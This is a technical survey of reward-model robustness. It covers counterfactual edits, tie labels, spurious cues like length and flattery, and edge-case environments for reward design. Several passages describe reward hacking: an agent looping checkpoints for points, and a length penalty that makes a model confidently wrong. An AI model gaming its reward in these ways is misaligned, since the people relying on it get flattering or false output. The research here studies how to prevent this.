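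Each revision took about five minutes and cost 65 cents. Two editors of the same review often reversed it in different ways. The places they changed overlapped by 42% for the shortest reviews and 16% for the longest.

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) shows that variety in the edits matters, using a task in which a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another. For example, a picture caption about two children eating pizza implies "the two children are eating". Changing "eating" to "drinking" reverses the label, and so does changing "two" to "three". If editors change only the verb, the number appears equally often with both labels, and the classifier learns to ignore it as if it were a spurious cue. In a simplified linear model, Joshi and He prove that edited data gives a worse classifier than ordinary data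 when the edited features carry less than about 77% of the relevant signal.

Their experiments agreed. A model trained only on edits that insert words reached 79.3% on new examples of that kind, against 74.9% for a model trained on the same amount of ordinary data. On edits that add or remove a negation, the first model scored 55.0% and the second 69.3%. Training on more kinds of edit, with the amount of data held fixed, improved accuracy on sentences from another source, but the advantage over ordinary data disappeared beyond about 2,000 examples. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) had also found no benefit over adding a similar amount of ordinary data.

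Reward models face a milder version of this problem because they learn from the difference between two answers. If an edit only adds a factual error, both versions are equally clear and equally long, so clarity and length cancel out of the Bradley-Terry formula and the pair doesn't directly affect their weights. A reward model can learn what matters from edits that change quality, but it needs ties to learn what doesn't matter.

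### The arithmetic of a tie

In the example of the toy boxes, comparing a large red box with a small blue one determined only the sum of the weights on size and redness. Now add a tie label stating that a large red box and a large blue one are equally good. Size cancels, so the difference in reward, Δ, is just w_red. A tie counts as half a win for each side, which gives the loss

$$\ell_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\ln \sigma(\Delta) + \ln \sigma(-\Delta)\big] \approx \ln 2 + \frac{\Delta^2}{8}$$

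where σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^−Δ) is the Bradley-Terry probability and the approximation holds for small Δ.

| Weights (size, red) | Loss on the original comparison | Loss on the tie |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| (0, 1) | 0.31 | 0.81 |

Moving weight from redness to size leaves the original loss unchanged and lowers the tie loss until w_red reaches zero. A single tie therefore removes the weight on redness, which a thousand more comparisons of the original kind could not do.

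This works only if the edit changed nothing else. Suppose the program that paints the box blue also shrinks it from size 1 to 0.8, and the pair is still labeled "equal". Then Δ = 0.2·w_size + w_red, which is zero when w_red = −0.2·w_size. If the weights still add up to 1, they become 1.25 on size and −0.25 on redness. The model has learned to penalize red, and it gives a blue box of size 0.85 a higher reward (1.06) than a red box of size 1 (1.00).

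Errors that vary in direction do less damage than errors in a consistent direction. If painting shrinks the box by 0.2 half the time and enlarges it by 0.2 the other half, the best fit under the small-Δ approximation leaves redness with only 4% of the weight on size. Similarly, if a rewriter that shortens answers occasionally drops or adds a useful detail, the harm is slight, but if it always drops caveats, the reward model learns to undervalue them.

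### Checking reward models against human votes

Bharadwaj and colleagues also used edited answers to measure how much reward models rely on particular cues, and compared the results with people's judgments. They studied length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each cue, a language model rewrote answers to contain more of it, then rewrote the altered answers back into plain ones. They compared these two rewrites, instead of comparing the first with the original answer, to avoid also measuring the effect of the rewriter's own style. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per cue, and the majority vote counted as the human preference.

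On these pairs, the presence of a cue correlated on average +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. The models' choices differed from the human majority's 39.4% of the time. This rate exceeded 50% for jargon and vagueness but was only 12.6% for lists, which people chose about as often as the models did. Labeling two responses a tie because they had the same content, when only one used a list, would therefore have contradicted these people's preferences.

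To repair the models, the researchers took comparisons in which neither answer showed the cue and had a language model add the cue to the rejected answer. They then trained the models on these pairs, with the original winner still preferred. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increases to overcorrection, since the models' preference for lists had already matched people's and their preference for flattery had been weaker than people's.

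The box example suggests why this kind of training overshoots. Adding the cue to the losing response is like comparing a large blue box with a small red one. The loss depends on w_size − w_red, so it keeps falling as w_red drops below zero. Training on a tie would stop w_red at zero, which is correct only if people are indifferent to the cue.

### Crome

Bharadwaj and colleagues had to name each spurious cue before correcting it. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) proposes Crome, a method that specifies only the relevant attributes. It starts from ordinary comparisons between two answers to a question.

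1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, names the attributes that determine a good answer, such as factual accuracy and relevance.
2. It rewrites answers one attribute at a time. If the question is how much caffeine an espresso contains, it might take a good answer and make the number wrong, or take a poor answer and correct it. The training label prefers the more accurate version.
3. The method then pairs two answers with an unrelated question, such as who wrote *Hamlet*, and labels them a tie. Neither answer is any use now, so whatever differences remain, such as length, should not affect the reward.
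4. A filter keeps the added pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.

Training minimizes the usual preference loss on the original and edited comparisons plus λ times the tie loss, with λ = 1:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{\text{comparisons}} \ln \sigma(\Delta) \; - \; \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_{\text{ties}} \big[\ln \sigma(\Delta) + \ln \sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

Srivastava and colleagues tested it on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning, and on reWordBench, which alters such pairs without changing their meaning, for example by paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text. They had to reconstruct reWordBench because its creators had not released it. The baselines were a standard reward model and RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons. The table gives accuracy for reward models built on Gemma-2-9B. "Separate" models score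 each answer alone, as in the Bradley-Terry formula, while "joint" models read both answers and pick one.

| Model | Comparisons like the training data | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, separate | 74.6% | 79.1% | 61.5% |
| RRM, separate | 74.8% | 83.5% | 65.7% |
| Crome, separate | 74.0% | 85.5% | 69.8% |
| Standard, joint | 74.6% | 81.2% | 60.0% |
| RRM, joint | 75.2% | 82.5% | 64.7% |
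| Crome, joint | 74.0% | 87.8% | 72.7% |

Crome was slightly worse than both baselines on comparisons like its training data, so a developer who used those comparisons to choose a model would have picked a less robust one. Much of Crome's gain on RewardBench came from safety, where accuracy rose from 74.7% for RRM to 87.1% for Crome's joint model. On difficult chat questions, Crome's separate model scored 65.8%, below RRM's 69.2%.

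Every version of Crome with ties beat the version that had only the quality edits. Ties made with unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench, while ties made by rewriting the worse answer to match the content of the better one worked best on reWordBench. Srivastava and colleagues favor unrelated questions because they leave both answers untouched, whereas a rewrite meant to preserve content may change it. However, ties made with unrelated questions directly teach the model only about off-topic answers. A model could satisfy these ties by giving every off-topic answer the same low score and still reward length in answers that address the question. The benchmark gains suggest that this didn't happen on a large scale.

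Crome's results depended on the language model that made the edits. With a weaker one, Gemma-3-27B, its joint model scored 85.2% on RewardBench and 67.9% on reWordBench. Its lead over RRM shrank from 5.3 to 2.6 points on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench. Srivastava and colleagues take the remaining lead as a sign that the method does more than pass on the editing model's knowledge. That seems right, but much of the benefit evidently comes from the quality of the edits.

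They also used the reward models to pick the best of N answers written by a language model. On harmful requests, the share of attacks that succeeded rose with N under every reward model, because picking from more answers gives a reward model's mistakes more chances to affect the choice. Between N = 2 and N = 32, the share rose less with Crome (from 32.2% to 39.4%) than with the standard model (from 32.8% to 42.1%).

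### Which ties to train on

A tie teaches nothing if the model already gives both answers the same score. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, use this to train on fewer ties. They work with direct preference optimization, which has no separate reward model but still implies a reward for each answer. If m is the difference between the implied rewards of two tied answers, the push that the tie exerts on the spurious weights is proportional to

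$$\tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\!\left(\tfrac{m}{2}\right)$$

The push is zero at m = 0 and levels off for large m. The simpler of their two selection rules picks the ties with the largest |m| for training, which requires only running the model. The other rule estimates how much each tie would reduce the reliance on spurious cues, and it performed about the same or slightly worse with language models.

The researchers tested the rules on Llama-3.2-1B with cues they controlled. In one task, the model recommends one of two hotels. Quality depends on price, distance and star rating, plus a fixed random term for each hotel. Seven other fields, such as the building's age, correlate positively with quality in training and negatively in testing. Each tie pairs the better hotel with a copy whose seven fields come from another hotel. In the other task, the safer of two answers usually has more emojis in training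 and fewer in testing, and ties remove the emojis. With 500 ties, accuracy in the hotel task was 74.6% when the ties were random and 92.1% when the researchers selected them by |m|. In the emoji task, selection raised it from 59.3% to 68.4%. On hotels, 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones.

Every tie in these experiments was correct by construction, or nearly so, and the researchers leave open how to build reliable ties from natural text. If some ties are wrong, the rule could select the worst ones. Suppose one rewrite changes only the wording and has m = 0.2, while another drops a correct step and has m = 2 because the model correctly penalizes the omission. The push from the mislabeled tie is 0.38, compared with 0.05 from the correct one, so the rule would pick the mislabeled tie first. Crome's filter carries a similar risk, since failed edits are likely to be among the pairs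 that an ordinary reward model appears to get wrong.

### Model-written edits and human labels

Some evidence from sentiment classification suggests that model-written edits can be as useful as human ones. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) generated edited reviews automatically, and training on them beat training on the reviews that Kaushik and colleagues' editors wrote in most tests on text from other sources, though the human edits did better when the test consisted of human edits. But ties made by rewriting an answer are harder to verify than these edits, because the rewrite must keep the answer's quality exactly the same, while a sentiment edit must reverse the review's verdict.

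Reward models can be tested on real human votes without editing any answers. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses votes by users who compared chatbot answers, and keeps the cases in which people preferred the shorter answer even though the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that always picks the shorter answer would get a perfect score. The length test in *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) has the same weakness, because the short human summary is always the correct choice over a padded one written by a language model. Neither test can detect the overcorrection that Bharadwaj and colleagues found, because detecting it requires human votes on pairs where either answer could win.

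### Separating the cue without edits

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* introduces CausalRM, which splits the model's representation of a question and answer into a causal part and a non-causal part and computes the reward from the causal part alone, without using edits or ties. A decoder has to rebuild the full representation from both parts, so at least one of them must store information about length. A penalty limits how much information the causal part can hold. A second reward predictor learns to predict people's preferences from the non-causal part, while the encoder is trained to make it fail.

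This may not put spurious cues in the right place. If length predicts preferences in the training data, the second predictor can use it, so training encourages the encoder to remove length from the non-causal part, where the method is meant to put it. Only the limit on the causal part counteracts this. The loss has no information about which predictive features are spurious, and ordinary comparisons can't supply it.

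The method still did well in tests with a planted cue. The researchers added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in training, and to 30% of each in testing. Compared with training on clean data, a standard reward model's accuracy fell by 11.4 points to 59.2%, while CausalRM's fell by 1.7 points to 70.6%. CausalRM may have lost less accuracy because the limit on its causal part makes it drop cues that add little beyond the content.

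Language models trained with CausalRM got 74.0% of final answers right on math problems, compared with 67.8% with a standard reward model and 72.5% with the best alternative. Training with InfoRM, which has the limit but not the split, lowered the share of correct answers from 66.9% to 48.0%. InfoRM's accuracy on comparisons was only 1.8 points below the standard model's, so comparison accuracy gave little indication of this drop.

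### When the pressure moves to another cue

Removing one cue can increase reliance on the others. Suppose the large box is always red and always on the left. If the weights must sum to 1, weight decay gives size, color and position a third each. Training on a tie between boxes that differ only in color sets the color weight to zero and leaves size and position with a half each. The total weight on spurious cues falls from two thirds to a half, but the weight on position rises from a third to a half.

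Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, produced this effect in a language model. They trained Llama-3.2-3B against a reward model and subtracted a penalty for length. As the penalty grew, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (word pieces), as intended. But the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the change. A likely explanation is that shorter answers leave out hedges, and reward models tend to give higher scores to answers that sound confident.

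Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from one that moved the problem elsewhere or overcorrected, even if the score uses the true reward. This is because the outcome depends on which answers the language model produces after training, and these may lie outside the set. They reviewed 30 published corrections and found none reported with enough evidence to tell these outcomes apart. They recommend optimizing at least two different language models against the corrected reward, then measuring length, confidence and flattery along with correctness. These tests can only rule out a shift to the cues they measure.

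## Edge-case environments that show what a reward overlooks

Lamparth and colleagues' proof implies that a fixed set of test cases can miss a fault that only appears once a system optimizes the reward. Similarly, a hand-written reward may work in every kitchen its designer tried and fail in the next one. The robot can treat the parts of the reward that those kitchens never tested as uncertain. It can also look for a kitchen that would expose a fault and show that kitchen to the designer before deployment.

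### A written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward a designer writes, the *proxy reward*, as evidence about the intended reward, but only for the environments the designer had in mind. In the paper's example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks of lava, so her reward doesn't penalize it, and a robot that takes the reward literally drives straight through it. But a reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behavior on every map Alice considered, so the missing penalty is no evidence that she doesn't mind lava.

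Let w* be the intended weights and w̃ the weights the designer writes for a training environment M̃. If the robot optimizes w̃ in M̃, its trajectories have average feature values φ̃. The model assumes that designers tend to write rewards whose resulting behavior is good by their own standards:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto e^{\beta\, w^{*\top} \tilde\phi}$$

where β says how skilled the designer is. Bayes' rule turns this into a belief about the intended weights:

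$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{e^{\beta\, w^{*\top} \tilde\phi}}{Z(w^*)}\, P(w^*)$$

Z(w*) adds up the same exponential over all the proxies the designer could have written.

Suppose a robot can carry a cup along a 2-meter route or a 4-meter detour. The reward has one weight on length and one on passing over a laptop, and only three pairs of weights are possible: (−1, 0), (−1, −5) and (1, 0). The third pair favors longer routes. The designer's kitchen has no laptop, and the designer writes (−1, 0). Let β be 1 and the three pairs be equally likely beforehand.

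| Intended weights | Reward of short route, detour | Probability of writing (−1, 0) | Belief afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | −2, −4 | 0.47 | 45% |
| (−1, −5) | −2, −4 | 0.47 | 45% |
| (1, 0) | 2, 4 | 0.11 | 10% |

In the first row, two of the three possible proxies lead to the short route, so the probability is e⁻²/(e⁻² + e⁻² + e⁻⁴) = 0.47. The second row is identical because the kitchen has no laptop. The designer wrote a zero for the laptop, but the robot considers a penalty of 5 just as likely.

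That uncertainty helps when the robot enters a kitchen where the short route crosses a laptop. Across the three candidate rewards, the lowest value for the short route is −7 and the lowest for the detour is −4, so a robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combined uncertainty about the reward with worst-case planning on maps where 5% of the cells were lava, and their robot entered lava less often than one that treated the proxy as the true reward.

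They also tested a spurious cue. Two sensors gave matching terrain readings in training, but in testing, some cells registered as target on one sensor and as grass on the other. A reward that relied on either sensor would have fit the training maps, just as size and color both explained the choice of the large red box. The literal robot went to the cells with conflicting readings, while the cautious one went to a target that registered on both sensors.

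In a harder version, the robot had no indicator for lava and instead received 50 raw numbers per cell. It still avoided lava fairly well when Alice's reward was a linear function of those numbers. It did worse when a classifier first sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier had to assign lava to one of those three categories.

The cautious robot avoids anything unfamiliar, including a pot of gold, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the key next step to be asking the designer follow-up questions.

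### Choosing the next question

A system can also ask follow-up questions that keep the environment fixed and change the reward. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) describe a flight-booking assistant whose designer forgets to penalize overnight flights. Her reward picks the right flight in training, so the system can learn from it which option she likes best but not how she ranks the others. The system asks her to choose between two deliberately bad rewards, one that would book a $6 overnight flight and one that would book an $8 daytime flight. She picks the second, and the system learns that she dislikes overnight flights. In simulations, asking about small random sets of candidate rewards led to better choices in new environments than the original method after as few as five questions.

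He and Dragan change the environment instead. Their Assisted Reward Design method repeats four steps:

1. The designer writes a reward that works in the current environments.
2. The robot updates its belief about the intended reward.
3. It picks a new environment in which the designer's next answer should reduce its uncertainty most.
4. The designer watches what the current reward does there and revises it.

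In the third step, the robot ranks environments by expected information gain, the measure that Tamuz and colleagues used to choose similarity questions. Here it is the expected drop in the entropy of the belief once the designer has written a reward for that environment. In the cup example, the belief after the first kitchen has an entropy of 1.37 bits. Another kitchen without a laptop would provide 0.19 bits on average, and a kitchen with a laptop on the short route would provide 0.51, so the method proposes the laptop. If the designer then writes (−1, −5), the belief in that pair rises from 45% to 70%, and the other two fall to 15% each. (He and Dragan simplify the calculation by supposing that the designer's next answer would be the intended reward itself.)

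The experiments use a simulated car that has to merge into the leftmost lane among two other cars and two traffic cones. The six features in the reward are speed, control effort, distance from the target lane, closeness to other cars, closeness to obstacles, and leaving the road. Varying where the cars and cones start gives 274,000 scenes for development and 91,000 for testing. To choose one scene, the computer compares 64 random candidates under 500 possible rewards, which requires solving 32,000 planning problems and takes about four minutes.

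He and Dragan compared choosing scenes by information gain with choosing them at random and choosing the "most difficult" ones, where difficulty is the sum of 1/distance over all cars and cones. With simulated designers and six different starting scenes, information gain led to significantly lower regret than either alternative (p < 0.05). It also selected scenes in which the current reward did especially badly compared with an average test scene. Some of these looked easy, including a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the car crashed. The difficulty rule kept selecting similar crowded scenes, which the designers had probably already dealt with.

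Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' own institution then designed rewards over four rounds with each method. There was no true reward for comparison, so He and Dragan counted seven kinds of violation by the resulting car: driving too fast, driving too slowly, accelerating or steering too hard, hitting a car, hitting an obstacle, leaving the road, and entering the wrong lane. Information gain produced the fewest violations on average. The experts also rated its scenes as revealing worse behavior than the difficult ones.

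### Bad driving that breaks no rule

Several of the scenes that the experts rated worst broke none of the seven rules. In some, the car narrowly avoided a collision. A collision rule has a threshold, so if it counts anything within 2 meters of another car as a collision, it allows a pass at 2.1 meters, however frightening. The rules also allow tailgating.

The search can find such scenes without using the rules, by looking for cases where different rewards the designer might have intended would lead to different driving. A pass at 2.1 meters may be the best route if the designer cares mostly about progress and a terrible one if they care mostly about distance, so their reaction shows which matters more to them. A search for rule violations would skip this scene. It might also waste the designer's time on acceptable violations, such as braking hard when an accident appears ahead.

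There is less evidence for this advantage than for the method as a whole. The main measure in the expert study was the number of violations of the same seven rules, which He and Dragan argue cover only part of what matters. For the subtler failures, they rely on ratings and selected examples.

### One environment at a time

A designer who has to satisfy every environment at once often fixes one and breaks another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let people write a separate reward for each environment. The robot treats each one as evidence about a common reward and multiplies the likelihoods:

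$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w_{1:N}, \tilde M_{1:N}) \propto P(w^*) \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde w_i \mid w^*, \tilde M_i)$$

He and Dragan support this way of answering as well as the usual one.

Ratner and colleagues recruited 30 people online to set rewards with sliders for navigating a grid, and 60 to do the same for a simulated arm moving near a person and a vase. Writing a separate reward for each of five grid maps or arm scenes took 51.4% less time than writing one reward for all five, and led to 69.8% less regret in new ones. Three follow-up studies with 80 people each varied the conditions to find where the advantage ends. In these, separate rewards took 25.7% less time and led to 43.6% less regret. The follow-up figures are a better guide to what designers should expect, because those studies deliberately included unfavorable cases.

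The advantage was clearest when each map contained three or four of the five terrain types. With only two types the trade-offs were trivial, and with all five the designer had to consider every type on every map, so the two methods performed about equally. The time saving was significant with five maps but not with three, seven or nine.

Ratner and colleagues also computed each map's *feasible set*, the set of reward weightings that produce the desired trajectory on that map. People took longer on maps with small feasible sets, but their rewards led to lower regret because fewer wrong rewards could produce the desired trajectory. Participants had to match a trajectory that the researchers had generated from a known reward on the same features, so every map had at least one weighting that worked, which a real designer can't count on.

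### A wrong weight or a missing feature

If the feasible sets of all the environments share a weighting, the features are sufficient for those environments and the designer only has to find the right weights. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites a taxonomy that lists *misweighting* as one of three types of reward error. If the sets have no weighting in common, every choice of weights will fail in at least one environment.

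Take the cup again, but suppose the reward has only one feature, the length of the route. In the kitchen without a laptop the person wants the short route, so the weight on length must be negative. In the kitchen with the laptop the person wants the detour, so the weight must be positive. More generally, a weighted sum has to satisfy

$$w^\top\big(\phi(\text{wanted route}) - \phi(\text{other route})\big) > 0$$

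for every alternative in every environment, and a linear program can check whether any w does. Here the two inequalities are −2w > 0 and 2w > 0.

A designer who has to write one reward for both kitchens will notice the conflict, because no single reward works in both. If the designer writes a separate reward for each kitchen, they will easily write −1 for the first and 1 for the second, and the conflict will appear only in the robot's belief. If −1 and 1 are the only candidates, the first answer raises the robot's belief in −1 from 50% to 88%, and the second returns it to 50%.

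The designer now adds passing over a laptop as the second feature. The robot can still use the old answers, but it has to compute the new feature's value along the trajectory each one produced. He and Dragan then recompute the belief over the longer list of weights, starting from the prior and multiplying in the likelihood of every answer so far, with the new feature included in each.

The short route in the first kitchen has features (2, 0), the detour in the second has (4, 0), and the rejected short route in the second has (2, 1). With the same three candidates as before, the belief becomes 15% for (−1, 0), 70% for (−1, −5) and 15% for (1, 0). The result would be the same if the designer had used both features from the beginning, because the model uses only the behavior that each written reward produced, so the designer doesn't have to answer anything again.

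An empty overlap doesn't prove that a feature is missing. If tilt only matters when the cup is full, as in the earlier example, a weighted sum of fullness, tilt and length can't express it, because fullness is the same for both routes and cancels from the comparison. The designer already has the right quantities but needs to combine fullness and tilt. Inconsistent answers could also leave the overlap empty. In each case, the designer can examine the specific scenes that conflict.

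The search for edge cases is much worse at finding missing features than wrong weights. If length is the only feature, the robot can't distinguish the kitchen with the laptop from the one without it, since both offer routes of 2 and 4 meters. The two kitchens have the same expected information gain, so the method would only by chance show the designer the one with the laptop, which would reveal the problem.

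Generated scenes can't show that a reward overlooks something the generator never varies. He and Dragan's generator moved two cars and two cones around a dry road, so no scene it produced could show that the reward needed a term for rain or pedestrians. They warn that a robot may fail unexpectedly if its development scenes don't cover what it meets later. Domain randomization and the search for minimal edits to a scene have the same limit. A designer can reduce the risk by including some random scenes and some recordings from places nobody designed.

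### Labeling behavior that never happened

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, don't need a designer to write a reward. Their method, ReQueST, invents trajectories, and a person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. A network learns the reward from these labels. To invent a trajectory τ, the method solves

$$\max_\tau \; J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

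where p is a learned model of which trajectories are realistic. J takes four forms in turn. It rewards disagreement among several copies of the reward model, high predicted reward, low predicted reward, or distance from earlier queries. Maximizing predicted reward is the most direct search for reward hacking, since it shows the person what the model currently considers excellent.

In one test, a simulated agent had to reach a goal in the lower left of a square and avoid a trap in the upper right. The agent started near the goal in training and near the trap in testing. Methods that collected feedback only on trajectories from the training environment never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time in testing. ReQueST learned to recognize every unsafe state without the agent visiting one, and its agent never entered the trap.

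The best value of λ depended on the task. The square required unrealistic queries (λ = 0) because realistic ones would not have reached the trap, but strictly realistic queries worked best in a car-racing game. These experiments used simulated people, and real people might struggle to label strange images. In a third test, on handwritten digits, the training environment contained only 5 to 9 and the test environment only 0 to 4. The researchers trained the image generator on all ten digits, so it could already draw the ones the reward model lacked. Without that, ReQueST could not have generated queries about the missing digits.

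### Searching for a known failure

*Adaptive stress testing* starts from a list of failures. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used it to find near-collisions between aircraft under a prototype of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system. The search controls disturbances in the simulator, such as wind or the behavior of other vehicles, and *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) gives the goal as

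$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_t} P(s_0, a_0, \dots, s_t, a_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_t \in E$$

E is the user-defined set of failures. Maximizing the probability matters because almost any system fails under strange enough conditions. The method of He and Dragan draws candidate scenes uniformly, so it has no equivalent safeguard against unlikely ones.

Even likely failures may not be informative. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) found that a search for likely failures often produced collisions the car couldn't have prevented, such as a pedestrian walking into a stopped car, and kept finding variations of the same collision. They changed the search to count only collisions in which the car had broken formal rules of responsible driving, and also rewarded it for finding failures unlike the earlier ones.

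Stress testing is most useful to a reward designer once the rules are clear. A near miss that breaks no rule is outside E, so the search won't look for it. Lee and colleagues' second version looks for situations where one system fails and another doesn't. After revising a reward, a designer could use it to find scenes that the old reward handled and the new one doesn't.

### Choosing where an expert demonstrates

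A robot can also learn about a reward by watching an expert in environments it has chosen. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pick the environment T in which the best policy under the current belief is expected to lose the most:

$$\max_T \min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_{R,T} - V^\pi_{R,T}\big]$$

V is the expected total reward, and the inner difference is the regret of policy π if R is the true reward. In the cup example after the first answer, the smallest achievable regret is 0.20 in a kitchen without a laptop and 0.90 in one with a laptop, so this rule also chooses the kitchen with the laptop. Unlike information gain, it ignores uncertainty that would never affect what the robot does. It also avoids environments that nobody can solve, because every policy does equally badly there, making the regret zero.

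Their clearest example is a maze with three goal squares and strips of lava. In a fixed maze, the expert always walks to the nearest goal, so more demonstrations never reveal the other two. With obstacles chosen by this rule, the learner located all three goals and the lava after three mazes, with two demonstrations in each. Random mazes didn't reveal them all, and some were impossible to solve.

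In continuous tasks, the benefit over random choice was less consistent. The table shows average returns in test environments the learner had never seen, scaled so that 100 is the expert's return and 0 is a random policy's. All three methods used 50 demonstrations.

| Demonstrations from | Maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen environments | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| Random environments | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
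| One environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |

Varying the environment helped in most cases, and choosing it carefully helped further in two of the four. On Swimmer, copying the expert's actions directly scored 130, better than learning a reward.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

With newer methods, people answer easier questions than "what reward would you write here?" *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) chooses an environment and two trajectories together, and the person picks the trajectory they prefer. The method samples several reward weightings from its current belief distribution, plans the best trajectory under each, and keeps the pair with the highest information gain. An outer search then changes the environment, for example by turning grass into gravel on a delivery robot's route, to make the best pair as informative as possible. CRED learned more accurate rewards from fewer questions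 than earlier methods, and participants reported less mental effort. An earlier version, *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025), also did better in new environments, though training a policy for every candidate reward was slow. CRED assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so, like He and Dragan's method, it would not detect a missing feature.

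*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) collects preferences between imagined trajectories that exist only as feature values, so it needs no simulator to generate its questions. This method matched or beat methods that collected real trajectories. The paper also found that a language model often wrote a poorly aligned reward even when the prompt described the true reward in great detail.

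Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the designer's reward and learn a correction g, so that the new reward for each step is

$$\hat r(s, a, s') = \hat r_{\text{proxy}}(s, a, s') + g(s, a, s')$$

The person compares trajectories from a policy that optimizes the current reward with trajectories from a safe reference policy. Suppose a racing agent loops through checkpoints to collect points, and the person prefers a run that finishes. The learner could raise the reward for finishing or lower it for looping. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' loss favors lowering it, on the assumption that written rewards usually go wrong by rewarding some behavior too much. The loss also keeps the correction g near zero where the written reward already agrees with the person. On a set of tasks known for reward hacking, the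 method needed substantially fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch, though a program rather than a person supplied those preferences.

The correction is a neural network that takes the whole step as input instead of a list of features. It could therefore learn to penalize carrying a cup over a laptop without anyone adding a feature for it, as long as the state includes the laptop's position and the laptop is there when the person compares the trips.

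## Transfer to new tasks, people and robots

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues learn a correction that is specific to one written reward. When the robot gets a new task or owner, its representation is the most useful thing it could carry over, because a good encoder leaves only a few weights to learn from the next round of feedback. Four things can change between jobs, and each requires something different from the encoder.

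| What changes | Example | What the encoder has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The reward, over the same features | The owner now wants the cup high instead of low | Keep the features that the new reward uses |
| The person | A new owner cares about tilt as well as height | Keep the features that this person cares about |
| The robot's body | One arm replaces another | Give the same output when both arms carry the cup the same way |
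| The environment | The robot moves to a kitchen with dark counters | Compute the same features from unfamiliar input |

A new person often differs from earlier ones only in their reward. People who want the cup at different heights all care about the same feature, so SIRL's encoder could help predict the preferences of a participant who had given no similarity judgments. A new robot or environment changes the encoder's input. An encoder that reads the seven joint angles of one arm can't accept those of a six-joint arm. RAPL's encoder reads images, and after training on videos of one arm, it supplied a reward that trained another arm about as well as the true reward did.

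### What the encoder has to keep

A learner can build a new reward on a frozen encoder only if the encoder's output contains enough to compute it. For some function h, it must be true that

$$R_{\text{new}}(\xi) = h(\phi(\xi)) \quad \text{for every trajectory } \xi$$

Two trajectories with the same encoding must therefore have the same new reward. If the learner has only a few answers, h should also be simple, such as a weighted sum.

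In the toy box example, a person wants the large box, so a designer trains an encoder that outputs size and ignores color. A week later, the same person wants a red box of any size. Each box is large or small and red or blue, so there are four ways to pair a red box with a blue one. In two of these pairs the boxes are the same size, so they have the same encoding and the reward model can do no better than chance. In the other two, the red box is larger in one pair and smaller in the other, so any rule based on size gets one right and one wrong. Accuracy across the four pairs averages 50%, however many questions the person answers.

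If the designer keeps both features, the robot can learn to fetch red boxes. But if the next person wants large boxes and only compares a large red one with a small blue one, color is a spurious cue again.

| Encoder output | Accuracy when the person wants red | Choice between large blue and small red, after comparing only large red with small blue |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 50% with any amount of data | Large blue, which is correct |
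| Size and color | Up to 100% | A coin toss, if weight decay makes the weights equal |

Bobu and colleagues separately require a representation to capture everything relevant to the task and to leave out everything irrelevant. Their score subtracts the reconstruction error and a penalty of λ per dimension. In the box example, the four kinds of box are the four states. If only size matters to the person, an encoder of size alone and an encoder of size and color both reconstruct it perfectly. Their scores are −λ and −2λ, so the smaller encoder is better. If the person will also have tasks that involve color, the best linear reconstruction from size alone has a squared error of 1.5. The scores become −1.5 − λ and −2λ, so the larger encoder is better whenever λ is below 1.5.

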